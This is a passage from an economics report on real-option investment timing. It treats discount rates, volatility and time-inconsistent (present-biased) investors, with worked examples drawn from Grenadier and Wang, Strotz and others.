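Chetty (2004), in *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, shows in a single model that a rise in the interest rate can either increase or reduce investment. A drug company can wait to learn which of its products will succeed. It invests at once only if the expected profit is positive and the interest rate exceeds the rate at which waiting would raise that profit. When rates are very low, waiting costs little and many firms wait, so a rise in rates leads more of them to invest now. When rates are high, a further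 rise makes more projects unprofitable, and investment falls.

The income project in the table has no such turning point, and its trigger rises with ρ throughout. The difference comes from the cost of delay. In Chetty's basic model, a firm that waits gets the same revenue later, so delay costs only interest. The owner of an income project loses a year's income for each year of delay, even at an interest rate of zero. Chetty's result holds with this kind of loss only if the loss is small compared with what the firm can learn.

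### A higher trigger and a later date

The discount rate does not affect how X moves, so a lower trigger always means earlier investment. Starting from X = 1, a rise in ρ from 4% to 8% increases the chance of ever investing from 50% to 61%. For an income project that starts at p = 0.04, the same rise reduces the chance from 50% to 30%.

Higher volatility raises the trigger but also makes X fluctuate more. The table gives the chance that the investor in the running example invests within ten years, or ever, for two starting values of X.

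| Volatility σ | Trigger | From X = 1: within 10 years | From X = 1: ever | From X = 0.5: within 10 years | From X = 0.5: ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.42 | 22% | 70% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20% | 2.00 | 19% | 50% | 1.4% | 25% |
| 30% | 2.76 | 16% | 36% | 2.8% | 18% |

When X starts at 1, more volatility makes investment less likely, both within ten years and eventually. When X starts at 0.5, more volatility makes investment less likely ever to happen but more likely to happen within ten years. The project's value then starts so far below the trigger that, with low volatility, it will almost never get there in a decade, even though low volatility also lowers the trigger.

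The average waiting time is another measure, but it exists only if the project is certain to reach the trigger in the end. Wong gives it as

E[T] = ln(X*/X) / (α − σ²/2)

which requires α to be greater than σ²/2. The running example has no drift, so it has no finite average. For a project with 2% growth, a discount rate of 4% and no volatility, the climb from 1 to the trigger of 2 takes 35 years. A volatility of 10% raises the trigger to 2.43 and cuts the typical growth rate from 2% to 1.5%, and the average wait becomes 59 years.

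Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, showed that greater uncertainty can raise the probability of investing, although economists had taken it for granted that uncertainty delays investment. Wong argues that it can also lower the trigger itself. In the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of financial returns, investors demand a higher return from a project whose value swings with the market. The discount rate therefore rises with volatility, which makes waiting less attractive. At low volatility, this effect outweighs the extra value that volatility gives to waiting, so the trigger and the average waiting time both fall at first and then rise as volatility increases.

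In Wong's example, more volatility speeds up investment only when volatility is low. With a riskless interest rate of 10%, the average wait is shortest at a volatility of 2.7% if the project grows at 3% a year, 5.1% if it grows at 5%, and 8% if it grows at 7%, all well below the 20% in the running example. When growth is 5%, Wong's formula puts the lowest trigger at a volatility of 13%, so between 5.1% and 13% more volatility lowers the trigger but lengthens the average wait. For a project with no drift, the formula puts the lowest trigger at zero volatility, so the trigger always rises with volatility.

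Researchers disagree about whether the discount rate should rise with volatility. Cappuccio and Moretto (2001) find that higher volatility can raise or lower the probability of investing, depending on which market variable adjusts. Lund (2005), in *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?*, objects that a more volatile project does not generally carry more market risk and that a probability is not the best measure of investment, but also finds that the effect of volatility on investment has no definite sign.

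The role of growth is also unsettled. Wong finds that uncertainty is more likely to hasten investment in fast-growing projects. In a later model with operating costs and a choice of production technology, Sarkar finds that uncertainty is more likely to hasten investment when demand grows slowly. The theory gives a firm answer only about the trigger, which rises with volatility if the discount rate and drift stay fixed. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Leahy and Whited, 1996) found that uncertainty had a negative effect on actual investment among US manufacturers.

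## Why does exponential discounting keep the plan consistent over time?

The trigger of 2 in the running example comes from a calculation made at a single date. An investor may wait for decades after that and can redo the calculation at any time. A plan is time-consistent if the investor who judges it best today still judges it best when its later dates arrive. The exponential investor's plan passes this test because of one property of the exponential function:

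e^(−ρs) = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ρ(s−t))

Here s is the date on which some money arrives, and t is an earlier date on which the investor reconsiders. The left side is the weight the investor gives that money at date 0, and the last factor is the weight the investor gives it at date t. The remaining factor, e^(−ρt), does not depend on s.

Suppose the investor has still not invested at date t, when the project is worth x. Seen from date 0, a rule τ for the time after t is worth

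E[e^(−ρτ)(X_τ − I)] = e^(−ρt) × E[e^(−ρ(τ−t))(X_τ − I)]

where both averages run over the paths that X can take from x. The average on the right is what the investor wants to maximise at date t. The two valuations differ only by e^(−ρt), which is positive and the same for every rule, so the investor ranks the rules in the same order at both dates.

For example, suppose X is 1.5 after ten years. At that date, waiting to invest until X reaches 2 is worth 0.563, and waiting until it reaches 1.75 is worth 0.551. At date 0, the investor would have multiplied both values by the same discount factor, 0.670, which gives 0.377 and 0.369, so the investor prefers the trigger of 2 at both dates.

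This is an instance of Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan from any point the plan reaches. The differential equation for V(X) depends on this principle because it assumes that the investor will value the right to invest in the same way a moment later. The problem at date t differs from the problem at date 0 only in the value of X, which does not affect the trigger, so the trigger is 2 at every date.

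An investor who discounts exponentially gains nothing from commitment. A contract that bound the investor to the trigger of 2 would change nothing, so the investor would not pay for it. A contract that fixed the date of investment would make the investor worse off. Starting from X = 1, investing on any fixed date has an average payoff of zero because X has no drift, whereas the right to choose the date is worth 0.25.

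### The theorem of Strotz

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which discount functions keep a plan consistent over time. He considered a person who must divide a fixed stock of consumption across dates, and who weights the utility of each date by λ, a function of its distance from the present. Under the best plan, marginal utility (the benefit of one more unit of consumption) times λ is the same at every date. Marginal utility must therefore rise along the plan at the same rate as λ falls, which is the discount rate.

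A person who draws up a plan at date 0 applies to date t the discount rate for a delay of t. When the person reconsiders the plan at a later date τ, they apply the rate for the shorter delay t − τ. They will keep to the original plan only if these two rates are equal for every t and τ. The discount rate must therefore be the same at all delays, so the discount factor is λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. With k = e^(−ρ), this is exponential discounting, which Strotz calls "the harmony case".

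Strotz left risk out of his model. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, give the equivalent argument for choosing when to stop a random process. If the discount function D satisfies D(s)D(t) = D(s + t), the best stopping date chosen at the start is still the best one later. They write that without this identity the problem is "in general" time-inconsistent. Some problems remain consistent without it. For example, an investor offered a project that costs 1 and will always be worth exactly 3 should take it at once under any discount function that falls with delay.

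Strotz's theorem also assumes that discounting depends only on delay. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the general condition, which he traces to a 1976 paper by Burness. Plans are consistent if and only if the weight given at date t to date s is a ratio σ(s)/σ(t), for some function σ of the calendar date. Many discount functions meet this condition, but only exponential ones depend on delay alone.

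Suppose the investor in the running example discounts at 12% a year until the start of 2040 and at 4% from then on. Long before 2040, the trigger is close to 1.5, the value for a constant 12% rate. It rises as 2040 approaches and stays at 2 afterwards. The investor still never wants to revise the plan, because the rate changes on a fixed calendar date. A consistent plan can therefore have a changing trigger. For the trigger to be constant, the discount rate, drift and volatility must also be the same at every date.

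### Consistency, stationarity and invariance

Writers often use "time-consistent" and "stationary" as if they meant the same thing. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties of a person's choices between dated payments:

- Stationarity: at any one date, the person's ranking of two payments depends on the sums and the gap between them, and not on how far away they are.
- Time invariance: the person ranks payments at given delays in the same way whenever someone asks.
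- Time consistency: the person's ranking of two payments on given calendar dates does not change as those dates approach.

Halevy proves that any two of these imply the third. The table shows how four investors fare.

| Investor | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% at every delay, always | yes | yes | yes |
| 12% until 2040, 4% afterwards | no | no | yes |
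| Hyperbolic, always with the same k | no | yes | no |
| 4% at every delay this year, 8% at every delay next year | yes | no | no |

Strotz's theorem concerns investors who are time-invariant, and for them consistency and stationarity do coincide. (Tyson uses "stationary" for what Halevy calls time-invariant, so the word needs care.)

Halevy also tested the properties on first-year students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later, and made the same choice for payments four and five weeks away. Four weeks later, the students chose again. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 48% were time-consistent, and about a quarter of those had non-stationary preferences. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had stationary preferences, but their impatience had changed between sessions. Only 3 of the 117 fitted the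 textbook pattern, in which a person is present-biased in the same way at both sessions.

Halevy notes that a student who runs short of cash, or does not trust the experimenter to pay, can look impatient for reasons unrelated to discounting. The payments were small and the delays short, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who holds a building plot for twenty years. But it does show that a person can change a plan without being present-biased. The models in the rest of the report assume time invariance, so any inconsistency in them comes from the shape of the discount function.

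### What a falling discount rate does to the plan

The present-biased investor of the running example has the discount function

h(t) = 0.5e^(−0.04t) + 0.5e^(−0.12t)

*Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (Tan, Wei and Zhou, 2019) studies the family of weighted discount functions, which are averages of exponential functions with different rates. The family includes h and the hyperbolic function, which is an average over infinitely many rates.

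If a discount function is the equal-weighted average of two exponentials, one at 4% and one at 12%, its discount rate falls from 8% towards 4% as the delay grows, because the 12% term shrinks faster. At a delay of 12.5 years the rate is about 6.2%.

This produces preference reversals. Consider a choice between 1 in year 25 and 1.35 in year 30. At date 0, the 1 is worth 0.209 and the 1.35 is worth 0.222, so the investor prefers to wait for the larger sum. In year 25, the 1.35 is still five years away and worth 0.923, so the investor takes the 1. An investor with a constant rate of 4% would wait at both dates, and one with a constant rate of 8% would take the 1 at both.

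The reversal is sharper in the version of quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a fixed present. With ρ = 4% and δ = 0.5, Grenadier and Wang's algebra implies that a payment arriving a year later than another must be 1.04 times as large to be equally attractive if both lie beyond the present, and 2.08 times as large if only the earlier one falls within the present.

An exponential investor can multiply the discount factors for successive parts of a climb to get the factor for the whole climb, but a present-biased investor cannot. Under h, the factor for a climb from 1 to 2 is 0.1875, while the factors for the climbs from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 2 multiply to 0.182. If the present-biased investor had to commit to one fixed trigger, the best choice would be 1.82 starting from X = 0.5, 1.73 from X = 1, and 1.68 from X = 1.5, because the investor becomes less patient as investment draws near. An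 investor who set out from X = 1 to wait for 1.73 would rather invest at once when X reaches 1.70.

The best plan from the point of view of date 0 has a trigger that rises with elapsed time, not one fixed trigger. At year t of the plan, the date-0 self discounts the following year at the rate that h has at a delay of t, and this rate falls as t grows. A year of waiting therefore loses less value to discounting the later it comes. The table gives calculations for the running example. The third column gives the value to the date-0 self of waiting for X to reach 2 if X is 1.7 in year t, per unit of money in hand in that year. By comparison, investing at once is worth 0.700.

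| Years since date 0 | Discount rate at that delay | Value of holding out for 2 | Date-0 self's trigger is at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.0% | 0.668 | 1.64 |
| 12.5 | 6.2% | 0.693 | 1.76 |
| 25 | 5.0% | 0.710 | 1.87 |
| 50 | 4.1% | 0.721 | 1.98 |

The last column gives the trigger for an investor who applied that year's rate forever. The date-0 self expects the rate to fall further, so its trigger is higher than this, but never above 2, the trigger at a constant 4%.

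If X is 1.7 in year 25, the date-0 self wants to keep waiting. But the self who decides in year 25 starts again from the top row of the table, because the next year is now the near future and carries a rate of 8%. For this self, waiting for X to reach 2 is worth only 0.668, so investing at once is better.

The present-biased investor's date-0 plan is the same one a consistent investor would follow if the discount rate fell from 8% to 4% on a fixed calendar schedule, as it does for the investor whose rate changes in 2040. The consistent investor keeps to that schedule, but each later self of the present-biased investor restarts it.

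### Precommitted, naive and sophisticated investors

Strotz distinguished the ways in which a person might deal with this. Pollak (1968) seems to have supplied the names, according to Tyson.

A precommitted investor finds a way to force later selves to carry out the date-0 plan. Strotz's everyday examples include Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest and his own choice to spread his nine-month salary over twelve months. He thought people would precommit more often if the future were certain, since committing also means giving up options. For an irreversible investment, this loss of options is a serious objection. A useful contract would have to specify a trigger for every future date, and a court would have to be able to observe X.

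A naive investor makes the same plan as a precommitted investor and wrongly expects to stick to it. Instead, the naive investor makes a new plan at each moment and carries out only its first step. Huang and Nguyen-Huu give an example where the payoff is the distance of a random walk from zero and the discount function is 1/(1 + t). The best plan at date 0 is to stop when the payoff reaches √(1 + t), which is 1 at the start, 1.41 after one year and 2 after three. The naive investor stops as soon as the payoff reaches 1, because each new plan resets t to zero.

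When the cost comes first, the same mistake causes delay. In another of their examples, the cost to a smoker of quitting grows by a factor of e^(1/2), about 1.65, each year. Under the same discount function, quitting a year later always appears to have the lowest cost, 0.82 times that of quitting immediately, so the smoker keeps postponing and never quits.

A sophisticated investor knows that later selves will depart from today's plan and cannot bind them to it. In Strotz's words, such a person must find "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz proposed that this investor behave like an exponential discounter whose rate is the discount rate at zero delay. In the running example that rate is 8%, which would give a trigger of 1.64. Tyson reports that Pollak soon showed that this solution was flawed, and later work replaced it with a game between successive selves.

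The model for that game came from Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), which concerned how much a nation should save. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) supposes that each generation in this game gives extra weight to its own welfare and treats all later generations alike. A generation decides how much capital to pass on, but the next one decides what to do with it, so each must choose its saving based on what it expects its successors to do. Arrow points out that the resulting path of saving can look like the choice of someone with a constant discount rate, although no generation discounts in that way. An observer therefore could not always detect present bias from behaviour alone.

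Laibson applied the same idea to a single consumer, and Grenadier and Wang applied it to an investor with an option to wait. The players are the investor's present and future selves, each of whom controls the decision only during their own turn. An intra-personal equilibrium is an investment rule that no present self wants to depart from if all future selves follow it. Tan and colleagues make this precise by letting the present self either invest at once or wait for a very short time and then leave the decision to the rule. Huang and Nguyen-Huu use a slightly different test, and the choice of test affects whether an equilibrium exists, as a later section explains.

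To apply the test to the running example, suppose all future selves will invest when X reaches 2, and X is now 1.8. Investing now gives 0.800 and leaving the decision to them is worth 0.770, so the present self invests and a trigger of 2 is not an equilibrium. Now suppose the future selves will invest at 1.5, and X has just reached 1.5. Investing gives 0.500, while waiting one month and then following the rule is worth about 0.504, so the present self waits and 1.5 is not an equilibrium either.

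Applied economists usually assume that people are sophisticated. Tyson argues that this became standard practice without much thought about whether it suits the problem at hand. He thinks experiments and field data should settle the choice between the two assumptions, and he expects a good account of real decisions to combine them.

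## Does present bias speed up investment for a one-time payoff?

A present-biased investor who receives the whole value of a project at once invests earlier than one who discounts at the constant rate ρ. In the running example, the trigger falls from 2 to about 1.67, which lies between the two values that failed the equilibrium test in the last section. This result comes from Grenadier and Wang's model, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2007.

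### The model

The project is the same lump-sum project as in the benchmark, and the investor is risk-neutral. Grenadier and Wang give the example of a merchant builder, who puts up a standard commercial building and sells it to an institution such as a pension fund. They expect individuals and small partnerships to be more present-biased than firms with professional managers, but note that little research had examined this.

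As before, new selves take over at an average rate of λ per year, and each self applies the factor δ to payoffs that arrive after the next self takes over. The selves are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. With λ = 0.08, each self is in charge for 12.5 years on average and does not apply δ to payoffs during that time.

Harris and Laibson developed this device for a model of saving in *Instantaneous Gratification* (2012), and Grenadier and Wang worked from a 2004 draft. Harris and Laibson also give a second reading, in which each self lasts only an instant and discounts with h(t), the discount factor averaged over the possible handover dates. Both readings lead to the same behaviour because a self never disagrees with itself while it is in charge, so one self deciding for 12 years acts the same way as a series of momentary selves deciding in turn.

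The model reduces to the exponential benchmark, with trigger X*, when δ = 1 (payoffs that arrive after a handover carry no penalty) or λ = 0 (handovers never occur).

The model also assumes that the investor cannot sell the right to invest. Without this assumption, present bias might have no effect on the building date. When X = 1, the present-biased investor in the running example values the right at about 0.19, but a buyer who discounts at a constant 4% would pay up to 0.25. The investor would sell, and the buyer would wait for X = 2. Grenadier and Wang give two reasons why a sale might be impossible: the project may depend on the investor's own skills, or the investor may know things about it that make buyers worry about overpaying. They also assume that no combination of traded assets reproduces the payoff.

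The discounting applies to cash, although people care about what they consume. Grenadier and Wang argue that nothing important would change if the investor discounted consumption but could not borrow, because the investor could not spend the payoff before receiving it.

### The naive investor

A naive investor believes that later selves will act on the current self's preferences. The current self discounts everything after the next self takes over by the same factor δ, which does not change how it ranks investment dates in that period. It therefore expects later selves to wait for X*, as an exponential investor would. It values their right to invest at δV(X), where V is the value of that right in the benchmark. Grenadier and Wang call δV(X) the continuation value.

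Let N(X) be the value of the right to invest to the current self. While the current self waits, N satisfies the benchmark's differential equation with one extra term:

½σ²X²N″ + αXN′ − ρN + λ[δV(X) − N] = 0

The extra term is the expected effect of a handover, which happens with probability λ per year and changes the right's value to the current self from N to δV.

One solution of the equation is δV itself, because the bracket is then zero and V solves the rest. The remaining part is a multiple of X^β2, where β2 is the root for the rate ρ + λ. So

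N(X) = δV(X) + AX^β2

The second term is the value of being able to invest before a handover happens. Value matching requires N to equal X − I at the naive trigger X_N, and smooth pasting requires the slope of N to be 1 there. Multiplying the slope condition by X_N gives

β1δV(X_N) + β2[X_N − I − δV(X_N)] = X_N

which rearranges to

(β2 − 1)X_N = β2I + (β2 − β1)δV(X_N)

This equation is implicit because X_N appears on both sides. In the running example, β1 = 2, β2 = 3 and V(X) = X²/4, which gives 2X_N = 3 + X_N²/8. The solution is the smaller root, 1.675. The larger root, 14.3, is invalid because this formula for V holds only up to X = 2.

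The equation also gives the range of possible triggers. If δ were 0, the last term would vanish and the trigger would be β2/(β2 − 1) × I, or 1.5, which is the exponential trigger at a rate of 12%. If δ were 1, the trigger would be X* = 2. Grenadier and Wang prove that X_N is below X* whenever δ is below 1 and λ is above 0. At X = X*, the investor would receive X* − I by investing but could expect at most δ(X* − I) after a handover, so waiting is less attractive than it is to the exponential investor.

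Each self of the naive investor invests at 1.675 while wrongly expecting later selves to wait for 2. An outside observer would see only a fixed trigger of 1.675, not the mistaken belief behind it.

### Three selves

A sophisticated investor knows that each later self will favor its own present. Grenadier and Wang start with an investor who has only three selves and work backwards from the last.

Self 2 will never hand over to anyone. It discounts at ρ for ever and invests at X* = 2.

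Self 1 knows that self 2 will wait for a trigger of 2, and gives half weight to what self 2 obtains. This is the naive investor's problem, except that the belief about the future is correct. Self 1 therefore invests at 1.675.

Self 0 knows that self 1 will invest at 1.675 if it is still in charge, and that self 2 will otherwise wait until X reaches 2. Self 0's continuation value solves the same kind of differential equation as before, but must equal δ(1.675 − 1) = 0.338 when X reaches 1.675. There is no smooth-pasting condition, because self 0 does not choose self 1's trigger. When X = 1.6, self 0 values the right after a handover at 0.309, while a naive investor would value it at 0.320. Waiting is therefore worth a little less to self 0 than to the naive investor, and self 0 invests at 1.669.

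The same procedure works for any finite number of selves. The table shows how a self's trigger in the running example depends on the number of selves still to come.

| Selves still to come | Trigger |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0000 |
| 1 | 1.6754 |
| 2 | 1.6689 |
| 3 | 1.6675 |
| No end | 1.6667 |

Grenadier and Wang prove that each self has a lower trigger than the one after it, because earlier selves have more successors who may act against their wishes. In the running example, almost all of the fall in the trigger comes from the first handover to a future self, because the second is usually about 25 years away.

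### Selves without end

If there is always another self to come, every self faces the same problem, so Grenadier and Wang look for a trigger that all of them share. Suppose every later self invests at X_S. The continuation value is then δ(X/X_S)^β1 × (X_S − I), the product of δ, the expected discount factor at the rate ρ, and the payoff. The current self's value of the right to invest, S(X), is this continuation value plus a multiple of X^β2, for the same reason as before.

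In equilibrium the current self also invests at X_S. Value matching then fixes the multiple, and the value function becomes

S(X) = [δ(X/X_S)^β1 + (1 − δ)(X/X_S)^β2] × (X_S − I)

The slope of S at X_S must be 1, so

[δβ1 + (1 − δ)β2] × (X_S − I)/X_S = 1

Writing β̄ for the weighted average δβ1 + (1 − δ)β2 gives

X_S = β̄/(β̄ − 1) × I

This is the benchmark formula with β̄ in place of β1. In the running example, β̄ = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, where the weights are those of the patient and impatient exponentials in h(t), so X_S = 2.5/1.5 = 1.667.

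Like β1 in the benchmark, β̄ is an elasticity. When X is at the trigger, raising the trigger by 1% lowers the investor's discount factor by about 2.5%, so the markup (X_S − I)/X_S is 1/2.5, or 40%. At X = 1, the impatient exponential has less weight, so the elasticity is about 2.37, which gives the committed investor's trigger of 1.73. A sophisticated investor cannot use this lower elasticity, because the self who makes the decision near the trigger will face an elasticity of 2.5.

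Grenadier and Wang look only for equilibria in which all selves use the same trigger, and they acknowledge that other equilibria may exist. More generally, Jin and Yang (2026) note in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* that backward induction gives a clear answer when there are finitely many dates, but that researchers have not settled on a definition of the solution for infinitely many dates or continuous time.

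Luo and Yu (2026), in *Local $W_p^{2,1}$ convergence of penalization for time-inconsistent stopping problems*, reach the same trigger by a different method. They first solve a version in which the decision-maker can act only when an opportunity arrives at random, on average K times a year, and then let K grow without limit. In the running example, their formula gives a trigger of 1.46 if opportunities come once a year on average, 1.60 if monthly and 1.65 if daily, with a limit of 1.667. They illustrate the method with a project that costs 10 and whose value grows at 2% a year with a volatility of 10%, taking ρ = 5%, λ = 0.03 and δ = 0.5. The sophisticated trigger is then 17.2, compared with 20 for an exponential investor who discounts at 5%.

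### How much earlier?

In the running example, an investor who starts at X = 1 has a 50% chance of ever reaching the exponential trigger and a 60% chance of reaching the sophisticated one. The chance of investing within ten years rises more, from 19% to 32%.

"Earlier" here means earlier than an exponential investor who discounts at ρ = 4%. An exponential investor who discounts at 7.5% would choose the same trigger as the present-biased investor, 1.667, so the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the exponential rate used for comparison.

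Grenadier and Wang illustrate their results with a graph for a project that costs 1 and has no drift, a volatility of 35% and a discount rate of 5%. The present bias is mild in that δ is 0.9, but λ is 5, so a new self takes over every 2.4 months on average. They report that the exponential investor invests at a net value of 1.88, just over 150% higher than the sophisticated investor's 0.747. The naive investor's figures in the table and the chances of investing are calculated from their formulas.

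| Investor | Trigger | Net value at investment | Chance of ever investing, from X = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, 5% | 2.88 | 1.88 | 35% |
| Naive | 2.08 | 1.08 | 48% |
| Sophisticated | 1.75 | 0.75 | 57% |

A smaller margin between the building's value and its cost makes a loss more likely if the market falls after construction, and Grenadier and Wang suggest that this may contribute to overbuilding by merchant builders.

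Foresight makes a large difference here but lowers the trigger by only half a per cent in the running example, mainly because the rate of handovers, λ, is different. The next table changes only λ from the running example.

| λ | Average time a self is in charge | Naive trigger | Sophisticated trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | for ever | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.41 | 1.35 |
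| 5 | 2.4 months | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| no limit | an instant | 1.17 | 1.00 |

In this model any degree of present bias lowers the trigger, because the investor can act at any moment and X can take any value. With only a few possible dates, a mild bias may change nothing. *Time (in)consistency and real options* (Schosser, 2016) studies a project with two possible investment dates. The project costs 100 and is initially worth 100. In each period its value rises by 25% with a probability of 75%, and otherwise falls by 20%. After one rise, the investor can take a profit of 25 now or wait for a 75% chance of a profit of 56.25. For a risk-averse investor without access to a capital market, Schosser's formula and parameters imply that present bias brings the investment forward only if the extra discount factor is below about 0.82. An investor with a factor of 0.9 would wait, as an exponential investor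 would.

### Why foresight hastens investment

The sophisticated trigger is always below the naive one. Both investors apply the same factor δ to what happens after a handover, but the naive investor expects later selves to use X*, the best possible trigger at the rate ρ, while the sophisticated investor expects them to use a lower trigger, which is worth less at that rate. Waiting is therefore less valuable to the sophisticated investor, who invests sooner.

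O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call this the sophistication effect. They distinguish it from the present-bias effect, the direct pull towards an immediate reward or away from an immediate cost. In one of their examples, a person has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the person, in that order. The person gives half weight to anything in the future and otherwise does not discount.

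A time-consistent person waits for the film worth 13. A naive person plans to do the same and skips the first two films, worth 3 and 5, because present bias halves the value of the last film to 6.5. The third Saturday's film is worth 8, which is more than 6.5, so the naive person uses the coupon.

A sophisticated person foresees choosing the film worth 8 on the third Saturday. On the second Saturday, waiting would lead to that film, which counts as 4, so the person would see the film worth 5 instead. On the first Saturday, the person expects to give in a week later and see the film worth 5, which counts as 2.5, so they see the worst of the four films right away.

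O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that, in their setting, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, whether the cost or the reward comes first. Acting sooner helps someone who tends to put off an unpleasant task, but it makes things worse for someone who already tends to take a reward too early. Investment with a one-time payoff is the second case, because the investor pays I and collects X at the same moment, so the net reward is immediate.

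Naivety can be an advantage. In Grenadier and Wang's graph, the naive trigger is closer to the exponential trigger than the sophisticated one is, and they remark that "self-delusion is somehow preferable to true self-awareness". They use the exponential solution as the standard for this remark, but note that economists have no agreed measure of welfare for people whose preferences change over time.

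With the figures used for the graph, the naive investor also does better than the sophisticated one when both are judged by the present-biased discount function. At X = 1, a present-biased self values the naive rule, as all the selves will actually carry it out, at 0.317 and the sophisticated rule at 0.286. The naive investor expects 0.334 and so is disappointed on average. In the running example the two rules are worth almost the same, 0.1921 and 0.1920. O'Donoghue and Rabin do not claim that naivety always helps with immediate rewards. A naive person may give in to a later temptation with a large delayed cost, which a sophisticated person would have avoided by acting early.

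### When the present lasts only an instant

As λ goes to infinity, so do β2 and β̄, and the sophisticated trigger falls to I. The option value of waiting disappears and the investor follows the NPV rule. Grenadier and Wang attribute this to the effective discount rate, ρ + λ, becoming infinite.

Impatience alone cannot be the reason, because the naive investor has the same preferences and still waits. In the limit, an immediate payoff has full weight, while any later payoff is multiplied by δ and discounted at ρ. At X = 1.1 in the running example, investing yields 0.10. The right to invest, which the naive investor expects later selves to use at X = 2, is worth half of 0.3025, or 0.15. The naive investor therefore waits until X reaches 1.17.

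The option value disappears because each self anticipates when later selves will invest, which causes the same unwinding as in the film example. A self who expects all later selves to invest at 2 will invest at 1.17. One who expects 1.17 will invest at 1.07, and one who expects 1.07 will invest at 1.03. A trigger of 1 is the only one a self will choose when it expects all later selves to choose it too.

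The same limit does much less damage in the saving model of Harris and Laibson, because a self who controls spending for only an instant can overspend only for that instant and passes most of the wealth to the next self. Investment is all-or-nothing, so a self in charge for an instant can take the entire payoff and use up the right to invest.

### Future selves as rivals

Grenadier and Wang compare the present-biased investor to a firm that fears its competitors. If a rival might take the market first, a firm invests while waiting still has option value. The present-biased investor hurries for a similar reason, but the rivals are the investor's own later selves. At a handover to a later self, the current self loses a fraction 1 − δ of the payoff, much as a firm might lose part of its profit when a rival enters.

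The naive investor worries only about the next self, and believes that self will otherwise behave well. The sophisticated investor takes account of all later selves, who will also be trying to pre-empt one another.

The analogy is exact when δ = 0, because the current self gets nothing if a handover comes before investment, just as McDonald and Siegel's innovator gets nothing if a better product appears first. The trigger in the running example is then 1.5 for both naive and sophisticated investors, because the current self puts no value on the payoff from investment by later selves, whenever they invest.

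Competing firms may differ in ways that one investor's successive selves do not. Nishihara, in *Preemptive competition between two firms with different discount rates*, finds that the more patient of two firms enters the market first, unless it has a cost disadvantage. Among the selves of one investor, greater present bias always lowers the trigger. Luo, Tian and Yang (2020), in *Real option duopolies with quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combine pre-emption between firms with pre-emption between selves by studying two competing firms under present-biased discounting.

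Rivalry and present bias both predict early investment when the payoff comes all at once, so early investment alone cannot show which one is the cause. Grenadier and Wang suggest that rivalry is the more likely explanation where many firms compete for similar projects, and present bias where a few entrepreneurs hold opportunities that nobody else could take. The predictions differ when the project pays an income over time, because present bias then makes the investor wait longer than an exponential discounter would.

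## Why does present bias delay investment when the project pays over time?

A merchant builder sells the finished building for an immediate payment. Portfolio developers, as Grenadier and Wang call them, keep the building and collect rent, and they often build specialised properties that suit their own operating skills. An exponential developer would build at the same time in either case. In the running example, a present-biased developer builds earlier than the exponential one if it sells the building. If it keeps the building, it waits until the rent reaches 0.120 a year, whereas the exponential developer builds at 0.080.

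### What the income is worth

Because h(t), the present-biased investor's discount function, is an average of two exponentials, the value of an income that starts at p is an average of two present values:

M(p) = δ × p/(ρ − α) + (1 − δ) × p/(ρ + λ − α)

Grenadier and Wang write this as

M(p) = γ × p/(ρ − α), with γ = (ρ + δλ − α)/(ρ + λ − α)

The factor γ is the present-biased value of the project's income as a fraction of its exponential value, and it lies between δ and 1. In the running example, an income of p is worth 25p at 4% and 8.33p at 12%. The exponential investor values it at 25p and the present-biased investor at the average, 16.67p, so γ is 2/3. An income of 0.08 is therefore worth 2 to the exponential investor and 1.33 to the present-biased one.

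When the project pays over time, the current self bears the whole cost at full weight, but later selves collect much of the income, which the current self discounts more heavily because of present bias. A lump-sum payoff avoids this extra discount because it arrives on the same day as the cost.

The result depends on the owner being unable to sell the income, which Grenadier and Wang assume for the same reasons they rule out a sale of the right to invest. If the developer could sell the finished building for p/0.04 to a buyer who discounts at 4%, the lump-sum trigger of 1.667 would apply, and the developer would build at a rent of 0.067 instead of 0.120.

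### The sophisticated trigger

Suppose every later self invests when income reaches p_S. After a handover, the current self values the right to invest at

δ(p/p_S)^β1 × [p_S/(ρ − α) − I]

Both the cost and all the income then fall in later selves' time, so the current self applies the same factor δ to both. While the current self is still in charge, its own value s(p) is this amount plus a multiple of p^β2, as in the lump-sum case. At the trigger, s must equal γp_S/(ρ − α) − I, the net value of investing. That fixes the multiple, and the solution simplifies to

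s(p) = δ(p/p_S)^β1 × [p_S/(ρ − α) − I] + (1 − δ)(p/p_S)^β2 × [p_S/(ρ + λ − α) − I]

The two terms are the values of the rule "invest at p_S" to exponential investors who discount at 4% and 12%, weighted as in h(t).

Smooth pasting requires the slope of s at p_S to equal the slope of the payoff, γ/(ρ − α). This gives Grenadier and Wang's formula

p_S = (ρ − α) × β̄ / [(β2 − 1)γ − (β2 − β1)δ] × I

where β̄ is again δβ1 + (1 − δ)β2. In the running example, p_S = 0.04 × 2.5/(1.333 − 0.5) = 0.12. (A trigger rule is an equilibrium only for some parameter values. The running example meets Grenadier and Wang's condition, and a later section explains what goes wrong when a project does not.)

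The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Let q* be the income trigger of an exponential investor who discounts at ρ + λ, which is 0.180 at 12%. Then

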